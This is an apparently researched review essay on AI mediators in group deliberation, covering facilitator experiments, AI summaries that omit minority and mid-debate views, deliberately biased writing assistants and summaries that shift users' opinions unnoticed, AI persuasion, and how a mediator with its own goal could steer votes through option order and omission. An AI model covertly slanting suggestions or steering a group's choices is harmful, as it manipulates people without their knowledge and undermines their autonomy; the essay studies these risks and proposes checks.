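Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group of five had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Eldoron was the best choice on all the facts, but each member saw only a selection that made another city, Myloria, look best. Groups had no help, a single message urging them to share information, a human facilitator without professional training, or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups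 with no help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of groups without help. Yet only 23% of groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without help and 30% of those with a human facilitator. These differences in choice could easily be due to chance, but a large benefit from GPT-4o is unlikely. If groups had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen Eldoron. Many groups therefore had the information they needed but still went with their first impression.

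A newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates, again with the information scattered among the members. The facilitator, GPT-5, did not know which candidate was best, but it could summarise, nudge quiet members or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of groups without one. The odds were 2.69 times as high with a facilitator, whether it wrote to members privately or to the whole group. The 95% interval ran from 1.15 to 6.28, so the benefit could be slight or very large.

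Córdova and colleagues' groups had an easier problem, because their members started with different favourites and so had something to argue about, while Alsobay and colleagues' members all started out favouring the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues' newer facilitator could also challenge a hasty agreement, while GPT-4o mainly collected and organised information. Alsobay and colleagues judged success by the majority's choice, but Córdova and colleagues required unanimity, which was much more common with a facilitator. Part of the improvement may therefore come from groups in which two members were already right and the third joined them. Córdova and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such a facilitator helps when there is no correct answer.

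### An AI that leaves before the discussion

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used AI only to prepare people for a political discussion, then measured how well they argued. Each of the 1,173 American participants considered one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. They spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and the other side's, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an irrelevant video. They then discussed the policy in groups of three without AI. The chatbot groups scored higher on an index that rewards giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. The effect was modest, at 0.31 standard deviations against the video and 0.27 against writing, and about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The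 improvement was concentrated in groups whose members initially disagreed. The same language model served as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores might have been higher for a style of argument that people had picked up from it. The researchers did check its scores against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages.

The chatbot also affected when people changed their ratings of the policy. While talking to it, 30% changed their rating, compared with 17% during the video. But by the end of the discussion, the average total change was about the same in every condition, and so was its direction. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because it compares people's final ratings with and without the AI. But similar averages could hide effects on particular people, or on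 a policy that only a third of the sample discussed.

The comparison also shows how much opinions can move without an AI. Across all three conditions, participants became about a third of a point more opposed (on a seven-point scale) to facial recognition and to work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Someone who had seen only the groups with a chatbot might have attributed the shift to the chatbot.

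That problem affects the opinion results of Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*. In their two studies, a total of 894 people in groups of three discussed a contested policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity, always with an AI facilitator. In the first study, the facilitator followed instructions that the researchers had written for each task. In the second, it followed one set of 53 rules that a language model had derived from the first study's conversations. In both studies, people's stances moved 0.15 points towards the motion under discussion on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in seven moving one step. Because every group had a facilitator, nobody can tell how much of this shift came from the AI, the other members or the wording of the motion. The shift was the same even though the second facilitator wrote 29% fewer words, which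 suggests that the amount it said was not the main cause. Participants also reported less friction in the second study, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two. One of the learned rules favours questions over numerical templates that could anchor a group, which would address the problem that Parisi and colleagues suspect.

### Why the results differ

In the city task, each person might know a fact that nobody else did, and GPT-4o often asked people by name for information. Everyone in a charity group had the same descriptions, so a quiet member could add an opinion but no missing fact. This may be why participation became broader in the city experiment but not in the charity one.

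Timing also limited what Li and colleagues' chatbot could do. It finished before anyone made a proposal to the group, so it couldn't pick up one member's proposal and repeat it until the others accepted it, as a facilitator in the chat can. It could still have led many people towards the same arguments, although it was instructed to remain neutral and ask questions.

The conclusions also depended on which outcomes were measured. Alsobay and colleagues would have reported a clear success if they had counted only facts. Parisi and colleagues might have concluded that their facilitators were popular and harmless if they had looked only at consensus and preferences. They found a possible shift in what groups chose by comparing facilitated groups with groups that had no facilitator. Liu and colleagues had slightly more participants and a newer model, but could not have detected such a shift because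 they had no unfacilitated groups for comparison.

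## AI summaries of thousands of opinions: whose views go missing

If 10,000 people each send a government 65 words, about as much as the Habermas Machine's participants typically wrote, reading all 650,000 words would take about 45 hours. Most officials will read a summary instead and take it as what the public said. If it leaves out an opinion, they can't tell without going back to the originals. Whoever writes the summary is therefore a mediator, even if nobody has to agree to anything.

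Enríquez and colleagues expect AI to replace the teams who would otherwise read, categorise and distil thousands of contributions. Human teams leave things out too, but different towns hire different analysts, who will probably overlook different things. A language model that many governments use could omit the same kind of opinion everywhere.

### Early trials with Polis

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* calls summary "literally the mechanism by which meaning is made". Polis's developers had found that writing a good report on a conversation took dozens of hours of skilled work. In 2023, they and researchers from Anthropic tried having Claude write one from the votes and statements in Bowling Green's earlier Polis conversation.

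At first Claude could read only part of the conversation at a time, so the researchers had it summarise batches of statements and then merge the results. In one merged summary, a group mostly disagreed with comments about the opioid crisis. Readers couldn't tell whether the group opposed more treatment, opposed longer prison sentences or doubted there was a crisis. A newer version of Claude could read the whole conversation at once, and its much clearer summary described one group as leaning towards treating addiction as a health issue and the other towards harsher sentences.

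The researchers also asked Claude itself to vote on the statements. Its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive group (p < 0.001). This is a good reason to check whether its summaries favoured that group, though it doesn't prove that they did.

They suggested two ways to check a summary for missing views. Organisers could show participants a summary of their own group's views and ask for corrections, or a language model could score how well the summary represented each comment, and a human editor could review the comments with low scores. Nobody had yet measured on a large scale how much such summaries leave out or how well a model could detect the omissions.

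### The gap between common and unusual views

Zhu, Yang and colleagues addressed both problems in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). They collected opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Six new people then judged each summary, which gave 4,500 judgments. Each judge first wrote their own opinion, then rated how well the summary reflected it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The opinions and judgments form a dataset called DeliberationBank.

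The researchers used the judgments to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries from 18 models. The results below are therefore predicted ratings, not ratings from the people whose opinions the models summarised.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether AI summaries represented minorities less well by collecting 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked all participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. They counted those who said yes as the minority and everyone else, including the unsure, as the majority. The minority's representation scores were lower for every model, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the tariff question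 and by about 0.02 for the AI question.

The researchers also identified minorities automatically, by looking for outlier opinions. With this method, the gaps on the same two questions were 0.03 and 0.04, and the gap across all ten original questions was about 0.036. When they split people into groups at random, the gap was only 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

These numbers are easier to interpret on the five-point scale that people used. One point on DeliberationJudge's scale equals eight rating points, so a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a rating point and a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3. Even a small average gap can hide the complete omission of some people's views. A gap of 0.3 could mean that every member of a minority finds their view covered slightly too thinly. It could also mean that nine in ten are as satisfied as the majority, while the tenth finds nothing of their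 view in the summary and gives it a 1 instead of a 4.

Some gap may also be fair, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will contain less of what a small minority thinks.

The two methods picked out almost entirely different people, with less than 10% overlap. People can be wrong about whether most others agree with them, and an automatic method might flag a farmer who shares the common opposition to tariffs but writes only about soybeans. Both definitions produced a gap, which is encouraging for the study, but neither identifies the people a policy would hurt most.

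A bigger doubt is whether DeliberationJudge's scores are accurate. Its training data may have included few unusual opinions, and it might give them low scores for that reason, which would create a gap even where the summary was fair. It could also understate real differences, because imperfect predictions tend to cluster around the average. The best way to settle this would be to show the summaries to the people who called themselves a minority and ask them whether the summaries are fair.

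The prompt also simply asked for an overall summary and did not mention minority views, so a more careful request might have reduced the gap. The study did not include summaries by human analysts, who might have done better or worse. The Habermas Machine gave minorities slightly more than their share of weight, but only in small groups whose members could object to a first draft.

Scores rose as the models were given more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can't make good use of larger collections. But scores may have levelled off because 100 comments on tipping already contain nearly everything people have to say about it.

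### When the order of opinions matters

The order in which a model receives opinions could affect which ones it uses. Zhu and colleagues reported in the first version of their study that models were sensitive to order, but in a later version they tested two models and found no meaningful effect. Enríquez and colleagues still repeated the original claim in 2026, although two of the three researchers had worked on DeliberationBank.

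Parliamentary debates provide better evidence of an order effect. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Using only the summary, another model then tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said. The researchers scored each reconstruction against the original speech, with a score near 0 meaning that the speaker was practically absent from the summary.

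They then fitted a curve to the scores. If x is a speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the curve for the expected score μ has the form

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

For Claude Sonnet 4, the three coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. Working out the curves for all five models gives these expected scores:

| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
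| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the first speaker's score is more than twice that of a speaker in the middle. With GPT-5, the score declines only slightly. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which are much smaller models, scored poorly for every speaker and left out many of those in the middle entirely.

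Speaking order in a parliament isn't random, and those who open a debate may say more that belongs in a summary. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models favoured the start of the same debates where the two small models favoured the end.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the order effect. But the effect shrank when the models summarised each speech separately, combined the summaries by theme, and then wrote the final text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the expected score for middle speakers rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while the score for the first speakers fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

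Cunningham and colleagues also found that the summaries represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they left out less of what those parties' speakers had said. This fits the lean in Claude's votes on Bowling Green, although the models and tasks were different. The summaries also represented speakers of less widely used languages less well, even when the models worked from the parliament's official English translations, so the translators may have lost part of the meaning before the models received the text.

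The scores are rather crude. In the researchers' invented example, a debate about buying doughnuts for an office, a faithful summary scored 0.77, a legitimate paraphrase 0.56, and a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions 0.50. The method therefore penalises rewording almost as much as swapping speakers' opinions. This matters more for the smaller differences between parties than for the order effect, where many scores were close to zero.

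It isn't clear why order mattered for speeches but not for the comments in DeliberationBank. Speeches are longer, their summaries had to attribute points to named speakers, and the two studies measured success differently. Either way, organisers of a consultation can easily guard against order effects by shuffling the comments, running the summary several times and looking for opinions that appear in only some of the summaries.

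### Why one AI is a poor check on another

A second language model may not reliably catch opinions that the first left out of a summary, because models' ratings of summaries match people's only weakly. Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same opinions, summaries and instructions as their human judges. Without examples, the models' ratings never had a correlation above 0.4 with people's on any of the four qualities rated (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The better models reached 0.30 to 0.35 on how well a summary represented an opinion. Showing GPT-5 five examples raised this to 0.42, but its correlation on informativeness was only 0.12.

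Suppose an editor has time to check one comment in ten and picks those the model scores lowest. With a correlation of 0.35, she would find about 24% of the worst-represented tenth of comments (assuming both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve), compared with 10% if she picked at random. She would still miss about three quarters of them. If she took the model's scores as proof that the summary was fair, she might be worse off than with no check at all, because she would stop looking for neglected comments.

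The low correlations are partly due to people rating summaries inconsistently, since no judge could predict all of that variation. But two models with similar training may also overlook the same opinions, in which case the checker won't flag what the summariser left out.

DeliberationJudge did better, with an average correlation of about 0.48. Its correlation for representation was 0.50, and at that level the editor would find about a third of the worst-represented comments. It took about 0.03 seconds per judgment, while most of the language models took more than eight.

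Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers tested DeliberationJudge. They randomly split the 4,500 judgments, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. Since six people judged each summary, almost every summary in the test must also have appeared in the training data with other people's ratings. DeliberationJudge could therefore have learned which particular summaries people liked, as well as what makes a summary good.

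The trained judge did much worse on new subjects. Zhu and colleagues tested it on two questions that were not in its training data, about phones in schools and flexible work. Its rank correlations with people's ratings fell from 0.38–0.49 on the original questions to 0.05–0.23 on the new ones. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1, a much larger model, on the same judgments, and its performance dropped sharply too. Anyone who wanted to use such a judge on a new subject, such as AI succession, would first have to collect many human ratings on that subject.

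This also makes the ranking of the 18 models hard to trust. Their average scores across the four qualities all fell between 0.55 and 0.62. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored about as high as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. Small models may be good enough at summarising short comments, or DeliberationJudge may be unable to distinguish good summaries from passable ones. Zhu and colleagues report that it ranked five of the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.70. But with only five models, chance alone would produce a match at least that close about one time in nine.

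The other check that Polis's developers suggested, asking participants, avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't require everyone to reply. If organisers asked 200 randomly chosen contributors whether the summary included their view, and 20 said no, the true share of missing views would probably be between about 6 and 14%. The 20 could also explain what was missing, which can't be learned from a score. Some contributors may not answer honestly, though, and participants can also try to manipulate a model that writes consensus statements. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* investigates defences that may reduce this manipulation but are unlikely to eliminate it.

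## Assistants given a bias on purpose: how far opinions move

The charity facilitators may have moved money away from one cause, but nobody built them or the other mediators described so far to favour one side, and accidental effects are a poor guide to what somebody could do deliberately. Other researchers have deliberately biased writing assistants, summaries and chatbots, each used by one person at a time, and measured the effect on users. Opinions moved towards the system's side in every case, and where researchers asked, people often hadn't noticed.

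### An assistant that finished people's sentences

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, gave the first clear demonstration that a biased assistant can shift opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestions with the tab key or ignore them.

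To slant the suggestions, the software added a hidden instruction to the person's text before each one, asking GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or, for the other half, why it is bad). GPT-3 still tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges later found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. The researchers chose this heavy slant to find out what was possible. A model with a mild, accidental lean might have a much smaller effect.

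People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their sentences for the position it was built to favor. Haste explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions. The assistant also affected people who spent four to six minutes on their posts, though less than those who hurried.

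In a survey afterwards, 35% of the control group said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant moved opinions by 0.19 in the other direction. The opinions in people's posts had moved further, by about 0.5 standard deviations. If people draft their comments for a written consultation with a slanted assistant, the mediator will receive views that are more one-sided than the ones they hold, and even a perfectly faithful summary will pass the distortion on.

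Most people did not notice the slant. When the assistant's suggestions matched their opinion, 10% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When the suggestions opposed their opinion, 30% did. About a third of the first group and about a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. The researchers did not test a warning.

They also did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to it. At the end, they asked participants what they had believed beforehand, and even these answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used. People may therefore be bad at reporting whether their own views have changed. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, and that figure could be too high for the same reason.

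### Harder topics and a failed warning

Four of the five researchers later worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University on two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances, reports the results. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments for the psychology news site PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

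In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote with a GPT-3.5 assistant that favoured the tests, some wrote unaided, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Compared with writing unaided, the assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. This group was not random, so comparing it with the control group may understate how far its members moved. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started out more opposed to testing than the control group did.

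The other experiment fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study by measuring people's opinions weeks in advance. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with a GPT-4 assistant that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The control group's opinions did not change, while the other participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side. Most people again called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

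The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions.

Warnings have worked better against a chatbot that argues its case. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of misconceptions. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers first told people that the chatbot was politically biased, agreement fell by 0.86 or 0.93 points, depending on how strong the message was. These drops were 28% and 23% smaller than the drop without a warning. Perhaps people can discount an opponent's arguments more easily than suggestions that appear while they are writing. But the warning only weakened the chatbot's effect, and since the chatbot was correcting misconceptions,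 the result suggests that a warning about bias can make people distrust good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Slanted summaries

A summary is closer to what a mediator produces. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, which left the two groups of summary readers about half a standard deviation apart. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the two groups with assistants in the social media experiment, although the participants here only read.

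The harm summaries also reduced people's support for related policies and their intention to act. The benefit summaries had no significant effect on either, so a shift in attitude doesn't always change what people support or intend to do. Familiarity with the topic made people harder to sway with benefit summaries, while general trust in AI made them easier to sway.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews in an experiment with 278 people. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the customers' own reviews, but they often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. Neither experiment tested whether an equally slanted summary written by a person would have had the same effect; it may well have, although one person couldn't write the summaries that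 millions of people read for every search.

### What open persuasion can achieve

An operator who didn't care about neutrality could have an AI mediator argue for one side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far this might move opinions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

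| Persuader | Preparation | Shift towards the persuader's side (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
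| AI | An instruction to supply information | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different kinds of human persuader.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

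Thirteen points is 13% of the scale, and the half-point shift from the biased writing assistant was about 12% of the scale used in that study. The topics, people and questions differed, so the match is partly luck. Still, an assistant that never openly argued with anyone seems to have moved opinions about as far as a system meant to persuade.

### The missing group experiment

The most direct test would be to bias a group mediator on purpose. Searches found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Researchers could instruct a system like the Habermas Machine to favour one side in half the groups. Members might vote down a slanted statement, or the group might adopt it, which would give it more authority than any one person's assistant could have. We can't tell which would happen from the experiments on individuals.

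In the closest experiments, the AI is a member of the group. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) gave an AI participant in group discussions a preference that the people didn't know about, but the study was about how prominently the interface displayed the AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape to each other in random pairs over 40 rounds, and a shared description gradually emerged. When a third of the members were AI agents, the agents contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions.

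Chen and colleagues then varied how firmly the agents held to their own expressions. They divided the agents' share of the group's final ideas by their share of its final words. This ratio was 0.60 with ordinary agents, which means that the agents influenced the wording more than the ideas. It rose to 1.30 when the agents were told to stick to their own expressions, but agreement in the group fell by 9.6%. It fell to 0.34 when they were told to adopt their partners' expressions. A mediator that pushes too hard might similarly reduce the agreement it was supposed to produce.

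These results need repeating because they seem to rest on very few groups. The condition with 12.5% AI had three agents, which implies only 24 members in all. A shape also has no moral stakes, and people who are trying to match each other have good reason to give way.

### Three ways an opinion can move

People may come to believe what they have written. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on several ways this could happen: people might adjust an opinion to fit their text, infer their opinion from it, or find that one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The best evidence for this is that the writing assistant changed opinions more than a list of the AI's arguments did. But people could skim the list once, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they typed, so attention may explain some of the difference. Williams-Ceci acknowledges that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.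 *Reactive Writers* (2026) also says that researchers do not understand in detail how an assistant's ideas enter people's writing.

The simplest version of this explanation does not easily account for the people who accepted no suggestions, because they had not adopted any of the AI's words directly. They may still have written about the ideas they had just read. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote their opinions and critiques without AI help, so this mechanism probably had little to do with their shifts. It would matter more if a mediator helped people draft their contributions, even if the help was meant for those who write badly.

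People also change their minds because they see a selected set of reasons. The search summaries fit this explanation, since participants wrote nothing and the two versions stressed different effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found more evidence when they limited some of the AI's replies to about 50 words, sent at human speed. This cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters. The limit also changed length and speed, but the number of claims closely predicted persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders as well.

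The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought their partner had made things up (0.05). Participants in a mediated discussion might therefore fail to catch a false or lopsided statement, even if they are free to criticise it.

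Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains all of their result, because people's writing leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually. For a consensus mediator, though, selected reasons are probably the most important of the three mechanisms, because every group statement and summary has to leave most reasons out.

Finally, people may move because of what they infer about others. Members may take a group statement as a sign of what the rest can accept, and may not want to hold up agreement. This explanation has the least evidence. Chen and colleagues found that people at first resisted expressions from partners they took to be AI, then gave in as those expressions came closer to the group's norm. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a more direct design, in which 127 people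 discussed questions with three GPT-4o agents. In one version, two of the agents began on the participant's side and switched to the opposition one after the other. This design can show how people respond to agreement among AI agents, but they may respond differently to agreement among other people.

Learning what others think may not be enough to change people's opinions. In the Habermas Machine study, groups that only read each other's opinions did not agree more afterwards. But those groups saw the real range of views, whereas a slanted mediator could make a minority position look like common ground. None of the biased assistants tested so far presented its text as a group's opinion.

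### Short sessions and fading effects

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and used paid online volunteers. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which people's views weren't too entrenched. The later results on the death penalty suggest that opinions on more contested subjects can shift too, although an average over four topics could hide a much smaller effect on one of them. Nobody in these studies used the same slanted system every day for a year, as many people use a writing assistant. Repetition might add to the effect, or people might learn to notice the bias and discount it.

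The writing assistant experiments measured only short-term changes. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

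This is reassuring about how a single conversation affects a person's lasting beliefs, but less so about group decisions, because a mediated group usually votes at the end of the session, when the effect is largest. The members' opinions may drift back over the following months, but the decision will stand unless the group votes again.

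## Where the mediator's influence enters, and how to measure and limit it

The biased assistants moved opinions through the arguments people read or wrote. A group mediator can also affect the question asked, the options offered and how responses are counted, and whoever runs it may not notice. The six cases below differ in how much of this an AI system handled and whether anyone checked for steering.

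| Case | Who set the question | Who wrote the options | Selection rule | What researchers measured | Steering found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Researchers | A language model, from members' opinions | Simulated election, then a real one | Endorsement, disagreement, changes of view | Unclear: groups moved the same way, but all had the same mediator |
| Polis on Uber | Organisers | Participants and organisers, filtered by moderators | Support in every opinion group | Votes | Not tested |
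| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and its partner | Participants and organisers, filtered and merged | Group-aware consensus above a cut-off | Votes, then the trained model's behaviour | Not tested |
| Charity facilitators | Researchers | Members, sometimes the facilitator | Average of members' final splits | Agreement, preferences, money | Possibly, by up to 5.5 points for one charity |
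| Summaries in DeliberationBank | Researchers | Participants, but a model chose what to keep | None | How well summaries reflected opinions | Not tested, though minority views fared worse |
| Biased assistants | Researchers | A model told to favour one side | None | Individuals' opinions | Yes, as intended |

Participants did not set the question in any of the six cases. Signs of steering appear only in the studies of charity facilitators and biased assistants, which compared people who had the AI's help with people who didn't. The Habermas Machine's team also ran groups without a mediator, but not on the nine questions on which its assembly moved in a common direction. Steering of the same size could have gone undetected in most of the other cases.

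### Choosing the options and their order

Suppose the three members of a town committee can fund one project, and rank the possibilities like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Ben | Clinic | Park | Library |
| Cleo | Park | Library | Clinic |

Two of the three prefer the library to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the park, and two prefer the park to the library, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair puts two projects to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore pick the winner by choosing the order of the votes, even if everyone votes honestly and the chair counts correctly. For example, a chair who wants the library first puts the clinic against the park. The clinic wins, then loses to the library.

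Ben can spoil this plan if he knows the order in advance. He likes the library least, so he votes for the park in the opening round, although he prefers the clinic. The park wins that round and then beats the library.

Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) proved that such circles can extend to every possible outcome. The theorem concerns choices with two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend on a library and how much on a clinic. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. There is almost never a point that no other can beat by majority vote, and without one, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and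 showed that the chain can end at a point that everybody likes less than some alternative.

Three votes are enough to do this to the committee. Suppose it now has money for both projects. Ana's ideal is £40,000 for the library and £45,000 for the clinic, Ben's is £60,000 and £45,000, and Cleo's is £50,000 and £63,000. The current plan lies between these ideals. The table gives each plan's straight-line distance from each member's ideal, in thousands of pounds.

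| Plan (library, clinic) | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who prefers it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 51 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 12.0 | Current plan |
| 41, 56 | 11.0 | 22.0 | 11.4 | Ana and Cleo |
| 60, 66 | 29.0 | 21.0 | 10.4 | Ben and Cleo |
| 60, 25 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 39.3 | Ana and Ben |

A majority approved every step, yet all three members end up further from what they wanted than when they started.

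A chair needs a lot of freedom and information to do this. According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), the chair must know everyone's preferences, and voters must vote sincerely, even between proposals they find almost equally good. The chair must also be free to choose the number of proposals, how far apart they are and the order of the votes. In practice, it is much easier to lead a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it. Feld and colleagues measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side. Pulling a group outwards takes a longer chain of votes when the yolk is smaller.

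Rules of procedure can also limit a chair's influence. Anglo-American parliaments normally include the status quo in the last vote, so a chair can only reach outcomes that beat it directly. Under this rule, the committee would have unanimously rejected the final plan in favour of the one it began with.

An AI mediator may come closer than a human chair to having the information that McKelvey's chair needs. The Habermas Machine estimates that information by predicting how each member would rank any statement it can draft. It doesn't use these predictions to steer the group through the order of votes, because it compares all its drafts at once. But Tessler and colleagues say that the process could continue through further rounds of critique and revision. If the group chose between the old statement and a new one in each round, a mediator with its own goal could choose which statements to offer,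 and in what order, to move the group toward that goal. One last vote between the final statement and the first would block the worst results.

Whoever chooses the options can also shape the outcome by leaving some out, since an omitted option cannot win under any selection rule. This works even when preferences don't form a cycle and whoever chooses the options doesn't know them. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI never voted on whether a chatbot should report illegal activity, because the organisers had removed that statement. In the charity experiment, the researchers chose nine charities highly rated by the website Charity Navigator, and groups could not give their money to any others.

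A language model can leave out an option without anyone deciding to exclude it. Suppose a compromise has a 5% chance of appearing in any one draft, and the drafts are independent. The chance that none of 16 drafts contains it is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. With 32 drafts, it is 19%. A slight tendency in the model to avoid an idea can therefore keep it off the ballot in many groups, with no sign of the omission in the votes.

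### Learning, conformity and steering

When members of a group agree more after mediation, they may have learned something, conformed to one another, or followed the mediator.

If people change their views because they learned a good argument or a relevant fact, most groups should move in the same direction under any competent mediator. People who knew little at the start should move most. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) cites two earlier studies that found deliberation had smaller effects on better-informed participants, which fits this explanation.

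Conformity should pull members towards their own group's majority, so groups that start on opposite sides should move apart. Conformity should also be weaker when people vote in private. Spada and Vreeland cite three studies in which participants adjusted their preferences to match their group's.

If the mediator is steering groups' views, groups with the same mediator should move in the same direction, as they also would if they were learning, but groups with a different mediator should end up with different views.

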